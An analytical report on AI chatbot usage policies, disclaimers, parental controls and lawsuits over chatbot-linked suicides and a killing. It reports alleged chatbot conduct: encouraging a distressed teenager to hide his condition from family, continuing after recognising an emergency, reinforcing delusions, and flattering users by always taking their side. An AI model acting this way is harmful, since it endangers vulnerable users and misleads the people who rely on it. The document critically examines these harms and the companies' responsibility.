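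Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots are not built to give verified information about themselves. They treat the chatbots' answers as evidence of what the developers trained the models to emphasize, which is reasonable, but the answers are poor evidence of how the products behave. They asked each chatbot what it does when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, and a chatbot can describe an excellent procedure that it fails to follow in a long conversation with a distressed person. Their finding that the companies' documents don't fit together is firmer, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

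### Enforcement

Developers enforce their policies partly by training models to refuse forbidden requests. Many also add classifiers, separate programs that score prompts or answers and block those that look prohibited. OpenAI also removed some of the erotic material from GPT-4's training data because it broke the usage policy. In such cases the policy, unlike a slogan on a beer advertisement, helps to specify how the product should work.

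The companies also act against accounts. Anthropic may warn customers or slow, limit or end their access, though it says that running into a block does not by itself mean that a person has broken the rules. Similarly, ChatGPT may warn someone who asks for child sexual abuse material, and repeated violations can lead to permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). OpenAI also reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports.

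OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of misuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), dated 25 August, describes a group of accounts the company banned for promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic responded by combining its rules on deception into one section, which now also covers networks of fake sites meant to influence the answers of search engines and chatbots.

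Such reports show that companies sometimes enforce their rules, but not how often, because they leave out the violations that companies missed. A total of banned accounts would have the same weakness, since it could rise if misuse increased, detection improved or companies banned more innocent people. Klyman cites a 2024 review in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they told users the reason for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Possibly nobody had broken the rules, but more likely Google was dealing with violations in some other way or not looking for them.

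The policies make outside checks harder. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to get round its safeguards without its permission. A researcher who tests whether a ban works therefore risks losing their account. The companies face a real difficulty because a researcher's test can look exactly like an attack. But by 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for better protection, and Klyman reports that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Anthropic now lets some security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. This helps the people it approves, but the company still chooses who may test its claims.

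Outsiders also can't tell whether the rules apply equally to everyone. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with governments. Both companies describe the conditions for doing so, but their contracts with customers are usually private.

Stricter enforcement would require companies to monitor private conversations more closely, and broad rules can block useful work. Klyman's examples include charities that advise drug users on how to reduce the danger, and robotics researchers whose work could have broken Meta's ban on using Llama 2 to help operate heavy machinery.

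### Bans and slogans

Acceptable-use policies can guide users and support enforcement in ways that "drink responsibly" cannot. OpenAI bans facial recognition databases made without consent, for example, so a company knows exactly what it may not build. Its lawyers will probably make it comply even if OpenAI rarely checks, because it could lose access to the model and be sued for a breach. The ban also gives OpenAI clear grounds for closing an account. Most users mean no harm, and they can learn the limits from the policy.

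The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman notes that it does not require developers to enforce them. China requires providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law.

The same documents also contain language much closer to a slogan. OpenAI opens its policy with the statement that "responsible use is a shared priority", which does not prohibit or require anything. The duty to evaluate output falls between that statement and a ban. It describes a definite action, but OpenAI cannot see whether a user has checked an answer, and nobody loses an account for failing to, so the clause has little practical force until something goes wrong.

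### The deflection test applied to three clauses

OpenAI forbids using a person's image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A fraudster who clones someone's voice to fake a kidnapping could obey this rule without hardship, so the duty is plainly fair. But he will not obey it, and a company that offers voice cloning could stop many such frauds by requiring proof that the speaker consents. The ban is a useful addition to that check, but a company that relied on the ban to avoid the expense of checking would be deflecting responsibility.

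The duty to evaluate output gives a more mixed result. OpenAI's terms place the same duty on a lawyer, who can look up a citation in minutes, and on a 13-year-old asking about a medicine, who has no good way to judge the answer. OpenAI can reduce errors for all its users at once, and it does work on accuracy, so the clause has not simply replaced better design. Telling users to check output is good advice, but OpenAI could give it on the screen without making it a contractual duty, and the company has already relied on its terms in court.

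The cap on compensation requires nothing of users and prevents no harm, so only the question about liability applies to it. The case for a cap is that a company could hardly offer a free chatbot to hundreds of millions of people if every bad business tip could lead to an unlimited claim. That argument is much weaker for physical injuries. OpenAI concedes that some states and countries do not allow such limits, and a court might refuse to apply one to an injured person.

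The dosing app's conversion error injures 100 of its million users each year and does $5 million of harm. If the app were free and courts applied a cap copied from OpenAI's terms, the maker would owe each injured user at most $100, or $10,000 in all. The maker would then have no financial reason to spend $500,000 on fixing the error.

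## Warnings, reminders and parental controls in AI products

AI companies also advise users on the screen to check a chatbot's answers, and more people will see the advice there than in the terms of use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the opening page warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". OpenAI later put a shorter notice next to the box where people type: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Companies have since added reminders that a chatbot is not a person, prompts to take a break, and settings for parents. These measures work only if a user or a parent acts on them.

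### Notices about mistakes

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on American adults. Most of the 603 participants read an article that ChatGPT had written at the researchers' request, arguing one-sidedly that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. People who saw the notice after the article relied on the article's claims about as much as people who did not. Another group, who first read a passage about why AI systems invent facts and repeat human biases, trusted AI less in general, but the article influenced them about as much. Each group had only about 100 people, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of the notice. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence.

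In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a longer reminder did better on one of two tasks given to 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated from photographs how many beans were in a jar. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

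| Task | Response to the advice | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic | Resisted bad advice | 44% | 56% |
| Beans | Followed good advice | 80% | 74% |
| Beans | Resisted bad advice | 39% | 47% |

The bean figures count people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. On the logic questions, a measure combining the two responses improved significantly. On the bean task, people may have become slightly warier of all advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. The reminder did not significantly improve people's final answers on either task. Bo and colleagues chose questions that nobody could look up, so a reminder may help more when people have a reliable source at hand. They also cite a classroom study in which a similar notice made students less likely to accept wrong guidance.

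Warnings can change what people think of a text without changing what they do with it. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) describes an experiment in which a warning led people to rate false AI-generated statements as less accurate, without making them doubt genuine ones. The warning did not stop them from liking or sharing the false statements.

A notice that is the same under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. More specific signals might, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that some backfired. People agreed with a model more when the display marked its uncertainty word by word, perhaps because the unmarked words then seemed reliable. The participants all had at least an undergraduate degree, and many already knew that chatbots invent things, so the results may not apply to less wary users.

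*Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models* (Berengueres and Sandell, 2023) calls blanket disclaimers a form of "blame shifting". It quotes a user who compared such a disclaimer to a newspaper announcing on its front page that its content may be wrong and that it isn't responsible. The comparison is only partly fair, because a newspaper's editors can check an article before anyone reads it, and nobody can do that for millions of private answers. A company that admits this in a disclaimer is being honest, but the disclaimer can also protect the company when users ignore it, as when ChatGPT's disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation case in 2025.

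### Disclaimers in medical answers

A chatbot can also include a disclaimer in the answer itself. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common health questions to models from five companies. They counted the answers where the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for models released in 2025.

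The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medicines. The averages for later years depend heavily on which companies' models are in the sample. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer 57% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% of the time. The four 2025 models were more alike, and none gave a disclaimer more than about 2% of the time.

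Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% figure is inconsistent with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays, about 26% of mammograms and about 26% of skin photographs. Even if the other three models from 2025 had given none, the average across all four would be about 10%.

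Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did, and found it in 97% of 908 answers that four models gave in July 2025. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, yet 89% of its answers in this one told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently. The questions also differed, with Sharma and colleagues using typical internet searches and Reis and colleagues using messages from patients who described undiagnosed symptoms and asked for help.

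Telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital helps more than telling them that the chatbot is not a doctor. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases, which a fixed notice cannot do. But a third of the patients had symptoms they could safely have treated at home at first, and at least nine in ten answers to these patients also mentioned seeing a professional, if only in case the symptoms got worse. Patients may learn to skip advice that appears in almost every answer.

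Even when researchers count only explicit disclaimers, how often they find them can depend heavily on the type of question. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's answers, 77% of Gemini's and 60% of Claude's. The fall that Sharma and colleagues measured is therefore good evidence that one kind of sentence became rarer in answers to one set of questions, but not that chatbots have stopped urging caution.

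It is also unclear how much removing the disclaimers harms patients. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented medical exchanges. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The exchanges differed in accuracy and tone too, so the study cannot isolate the disclaimers' effect. People generally trusted wrong advice less, but 36% thought wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate.

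Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. They consider this dangerous because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. But judging by Denecke and Gabarron's evidence, a company would protect patients better by reducing errors than by restoring the disclaimers.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not a person

Several governments now require companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a similar reminder, and a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies to make sure people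 know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

It is usually obvious to people that a chatbot is an AI system, even without a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI system, including those who saw no label. The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one.

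A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so. Support rose by only 6.3 points. This disclosure gave people useful information they did not have, but it depends on the campaign telling the truth about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Telling users how a chatbot behaves does not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and were less inclined to use it again,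 but they were about as sure that they had been right and no more willing to apologize or make amends.

The stronger banner also did not make people feel any less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a factual warning does not change. They recommend changing the model, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side. The company can make that change for everyone, whereas a warning relies on each user to distrust sympathy when they most want it.

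None of these experiments looked specifically at lonely people. Two communication researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argue that a person who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when it repeats that it is not human (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). WUWM, a Milwaukee public radio station, reports that they also worry people may confide more in a chatbot if they know it is a machine, although the law does not protect what they tell it as it protects a conversation with a doctor.

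Their article is an opinion piece, not a trial, and Michigan State University (2026) notes that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Caution about reminders is reasonable because most people already know that a chatbot isn't human. A reminder might still help a young child or someone who has come to believe the chatbot is human, but those users need more than a message every three hours.

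### Breaks and repeated warnings

In August 2025 OpenAI began asking users during long ChatGPT sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Users can dismiss the reminder with a click and carry on. It resembles the pop-ups on gambling machines, which players remembered but which did not reliably change how they played.

Companies that warn users too rarely may do so too late, but people learn to ignore warnings that appear all the time. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warned people about risks while they used ChatGPT or Claude. It recommends putting serious concerns first, cutting redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. Every participant used the chatbots first without warnings and then with them, so other changes between the two periods could explain differences in behaviour.

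### Parental controls and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and memory. Parents cannot normally read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs that the teenager is in serious distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced a similar alert for adults, who would be able to name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if they might need support.

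The same post reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls and stated that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it gave no figure for how many used the controls. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the controls cover most teenage users or very few.

Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to US senators that October, Raine called it "offensive" and ineffective to shift responsibility to parents when a product's design endangers its users. He cited a Washington Post writer who had bypassed the new parental controls in minutes. One journalist's test does not show how many teenagers bypass them, but the controls apply only to a linked account, so a teenager can avoid them by opening another one.

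Parental controls also depend on parents knowing that there is a danger. Raine and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a homework helper. He said they would never have let Adam use it if they had been warned, which is a reason to tell parents plainly about the risks before their children start. It does not follow that parents are the people who can most easily prevent the harm. Raine believes that OpenAI's systems were flagging Adam's conversations, while he and his wife had no such information.

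Adults must choose a trusted contact in advance. The feature may help those who have a close friend or relative to name, but the most isolated users may have nobody.

### Whom users blame

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about manipulative chatbot behaviour. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. Thirteen blamed the model and 11 the company when a chatbot supplied academic references that looked invented. Participants blamed users more when the chatbot flattered them, with six holding the user responsible. One said that people "just blindly trust" the system.

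Participants missed the flattery half the time, and one pointed out that users cannot avoid manipulation they do not notice. This is a strong objection to blaming users for being manipulated, but it is weaker for users who noticed the flattery and preferred it anyway, as eight participants did.

Disclaimers made it harder for some participants to decide who was responsible. One blamed both the model and the company but thought the disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". Shi and colleagues did not compare responses with and without a disclaimer, so the interviews cannot show that disclaimers reduce the blame companies receive. Most participants were also young. A mock-jury experiment like the one by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues could test whether disclaimers reduce blame by telling only half the jurors that the user had seen a warning.

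### AI lessons that AI companies pay for

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 American teachers over five years. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argued that teachers should help decide how schools use AI, rather than leaving it to technology companies. That is a good reason for a union to accept the money, since its members will encounter AI in their classrooms whether or not they are trained.

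Alcohol companies pay for lessons too. Diageo, which makes Guinness and Smirnoff, funds Smashed, a play and workshop about underage drinking that tours schools. In 2022 van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues analysed Smashed and two other industry-funded British programmes. They found that the materials presented moderate drinking as normal, gave incomplete or misleading information about harms such as cancer, and stressed young people's own choices and the influence of their friends.

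The academy differs from Smashed in some important ways. It teaches adults, and it is run by a union that can criticize the companies. Most people also have a legitimate use for AI skills, whereas schoolchildren don't need to learn to drink. But the companies have a more direct commercial interest in the academy than Diageo has in Smashed, because teachers who learn to use AI may bring the companies' products into their schools. The course content therefore matters more than the funding. A course that taught teachers to test a chatbot on their own subject, and to decide when not to use one, would be useful to them even if it reduced the funders' sales.

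Such lessons may also help less than their supporters hope. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Longer training could work better, and teachers may need it for other reasons, but it cannot replace a more accurate product.

### Safeguards that need no action from the user

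Several AI companies have added safeguards, especially for minors, that, like refusals, work without anyone reading a notice or changing a setting. In November 2025, Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

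That same month, OpenAI began to estimate the ages of ChatGPT users. It bases the estimates on signals such as the time of day people use the product and how long they have had an account. ChatGPT applies stricter limits on sensitive content to users classified as probably under 18, and adults who are misclassified can remove the limits by proving their age. This protects teenagers whose parents don't know about the parental controls.

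A system that restricts teenagers will also restrict some adults by mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system correctly identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. It would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults, and ten teenagers would still have the adult version. The adults could remove the limits with a selfie or an identity document, which takes little time but means giving personal information to a company.

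Refusals can also fail. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Raine told the senators that the warnings in his son's conversations eventually stopped. By February 2026 OpenAI was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which address this weakness more directly than break reminders do.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation in rare cases where a user persists with abusive or harmful requests. It did so mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The user can start a new conversation immediately, and Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation when people might be in danger of harming themselves or others.

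Raine wants ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with minors at all. He argues that such conversations take the place of people who could step in. OpenAI instead trains ChatGPT to calm the conversation and guide the person towards help. A flat refusal is easier to test, but it could leave a teenager alone at a dangerous moment if nobody else learns of the distress. The company could reduce that danger by alerting a parent or an emergency service without waiting for the teenager to ask for help.

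## The misuse defence in lawsuits over chatbot harm

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after his death. OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death and that Adam had misused the chatbot. By December 2026 the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in the city, but no court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence.

### What the Raine family alleges

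In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine say their son Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, urged him to hide from them how serious things were, and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that it recognized a medical emergency and continued the conversation.

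The parents' legal claims concern OpenAI's decisions more than any single reply. They object that ChatGPT stored personal details in its memory, imitated human empathy, and tended to agree with whatever Adam felt. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules. In 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching the GPT-4o model, OpenAI instead told the chatbot to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, according to the parents, OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

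The new rules may not have caused that increase, because a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more anyway. The earlier refusals still help the family, because they make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have built a chatbot that refused. OpenAI can still argue that refusing would have been worse for people in distress.

The Raines are suing mainly under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, and negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. The family applies both theories to ChatGPT's design and to OpenAI's failure to warn families about it. They are also suing Sam Altman personally, and they want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

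### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people had ignored his cries for help.

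In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's lawyers then argued in the alternative that, if anything could count as a cause of the death, the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* lists the terms of use they relied on, including a restriction on users under 18, a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and a clause that makes use of the product "at your sole risk". OpenAI also accused Adam of getting round its safeguards and invoked Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

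OpenAI responded publicly the same day in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It expressed sympathy for the family but said it had to respond to specific and serious allegations. It said the parents had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

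Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing". He accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else, and of arguing that Adam broke its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI is entitled to ask for context, since plaintiffs naturally quote the worst passages, but its own figure needs context too. A hundred referrals over about seven months is roughly one every two days, and Adam was sometimes sending hundreds of messages a day. The total also does not show whether the referrals came at the most dangerous moments or what ChatGPT wrote after them.

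### When misuse defeats a claim

Under California law, the Raines must first connect a defect or carelessness to the death. They can prove that the design was defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, the argument that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

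National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that these tests can be difficult to apply to AI because developers often cannot trace a particular reply to anything they programmed. It may therefore be hard to say which alternative design would have prevented the reply. This is less of a problem when the family objects to a rule the company wrote, such as an instruction for the chatbot to stay in the conversation.

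Once the family has proved its case, misuse defeats the claim completely only if the company proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the claim survives, but a jury may still reduce the damages because the user was careless. Foreseeability matters because a maker can take precautions only against uses it could have expected. OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" covers both a complete defence and reduced damages.

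OpenAI will find it hard to show that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable. It had banned certain uses related to self-harm and, according to the family, had written instructions for handling such conversations. The 100 referrals it cites in its defence suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger. In their original complaint, the parents alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had picked up more than 200 mentions of suicide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

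The company has a better chance if it argues more narrowly that it could foresee conversations about suicide but not a user's deliberate efforts to defeat its protections. It would still have to explain why such efforts were extraordinary, since people have tried to get round chatbots' restrictions for as long as chatbots have had them. A safeguard that a distressed 16-year-old can defeat also may not have been reasonable in the first place.

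Causation may be a stronger defence than misuse. American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and a death, with exceptions, for instance, where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. The family therefore has to prove more than that ChatGPT's responses were poor. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant but not decisive, because someone can be at risk for years and still die as a result of what another party does.

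### An example with $10 million in damages

Suppose a jury values a family's losses at $10 million and finds that a chatbot's defective design helped cause a death. If the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the user, the company pays $7 million, but if it finds instead that unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause, the company pays nothing.

| Jury's finding | Company pays in California | Company pays in Florida |
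|---|---|---|
| Defective design; user not at fault | $10 million | $10 million |
| Defective design; user 30% at fault | $7 million | $7 million |
| Defective design; user 60% at fault | $4 million | $0 |
| Unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause | $0 | $0 |

Since 2023, Florida has barred most plaintiffs who bear more than half the fault from recovering damages, whereas California only reduces their damages. Rose Cipollone's estate lost its failure-to-warn damages under a rule like Florida's.

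Blaming other people can also save a company money. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of losses such as the loss of a child's companionship, so it may owe less if the jury assigns fault to somebody else. OpenAI's remark that people ignored Adam's cries for help could matter for this reason, though most people have no legal duty to respond to such cries.

In California, a jury must compare a 16-year-old's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, not that of an adult. This makes the jury less likely to assign him a large share of the fault, especially if he was ill and the product encouraged the conduct that the company now calls misuse.

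### What the terms of use can add

Banning a behaviour in a contract does not make it unforeseeable. If anything, a ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm shows that OpenAI had thought of the possibility. The ban could still count against a user when the jury divides fault, as a warning might, but only if the jury believes the user knew about the ban and was able to follow it.

The age rule has a similar weakness. OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, and Adam's parents thought of it as a homework helper, so it is debatable whether he broke the rule. They also allege that OpenAI accepted him as a paying subscriber. A company that sells subscriptions without checking ages should expect some customers under 18.

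The "sole risk" clause is also a doubtful defence in a lawsuit over a death. California courts generally do not let manufacturers use a contract to escape strict liability for injuring consumers, and state law lets minors cancel most contracts. The clause is more likely to help OpenAI against an adult who lost money by relying on a bad answer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important early ruling came in a case against Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's fictional characters.

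On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she allowed claims including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. Futurism quoted her as saying the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

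Character Technologies also argued that its app was a service, not a product, which would have taken it outside product liability law. Conway disagreed where Garcia's complaint concerned specific design features. A court can therefore examine the lack of an age check, for example, without deciding whether every sentence a chatbot writes is a product.

Conway was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, and no jury considered how much of the fault, if any, lay with the 14-year-old.

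George Mason University (2026) notes that a Politico writer called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". But Character Technologies settled the case about fifteen months after Garcia sued, whereas cigarette companies fought individual smokers for decades before paying any of them.

### Disclaimers and responsibility for outputs

OpenAI's warnings helped it win a defamation case. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI tried early on to have the case dismissed, arguing that Riehl knew the claims were false and that its terms warned of invented facts. The judge refused in January 2024, but OpenAI later won.

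OpenAI's arguments succeeded once there was evidence to support them, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, could check the real lawsuit, and soon found that the accusation was false. The judge held that in those circumstances a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. She also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters had admitted that he suffered no harm.

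The ruling is sensible for a journalist who had the original document, but it helps OpenAI much less against the Raines. Their complaint does not depend on Adam having believed a false statement, so a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would not have addressed the danger they allege.

A German court took a stricter view and held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The Munich Regional Court rejected that argument on 11 November 2025, because the prompts were simple requests for the lyrics, while OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model that had memorized the lyrics. The ruling was open to appeal.

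The Munich case concerned copyright, so it is not a precedent for a wrongful-death suit in California. But its reasoning fits the deflection test, since users cannot see what the model has stored and OpenAI can prevent the copying for everyone by filtering or paying. Someone who spent hours prompting a model until it produced protected text would contribute more to the result.

### The coordinated cases in California

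California allows one judge to manage similar lawsuits from different counties. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted a request to coordinate twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). Most of the families had made the request, and OpenAI supported it. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son.

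The order paused every case until a new judge took over, and it specifically halted challenges to the pleadings. This is one reason OpenAI's defences went untested for so long. Coordination also helps the families, who keep their separate claims but can share the cost of experts and of searching the company's records. Smokers suing alone could seldom afford either.

Judge Ethan Schulman now manages the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August and that Microsoft is also a defendant. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, filed one of the newest. Habib said his son would not have used ChatGPT had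 he known of a risk, which supports a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users.

OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims, which don't require them to prove carelessness. They could still sue for negligence.

He may also have to consider Section 230, which protects a website from liability for what its users post. A chatbot, however, composes its own replies. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful-death cases. That is the more natural reading of the law, though OpenAI can point out that a reply draws on the user's words and on text that other people wrote.

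### Victims who never used the chatbot

The misuse defence works differently when a user harms someone else. First County Bank's case alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's paranoid delusions before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Because Adams had not agreed to OpenAI's terms and could not have misused ChatGPT, OpenAI cannot reduce the damages by blaming her, though it can still blame her son.

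His own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss that case because of the parallel suit in California. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and, according to Courthouse News, accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law". The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address who was to blame for the deaths.

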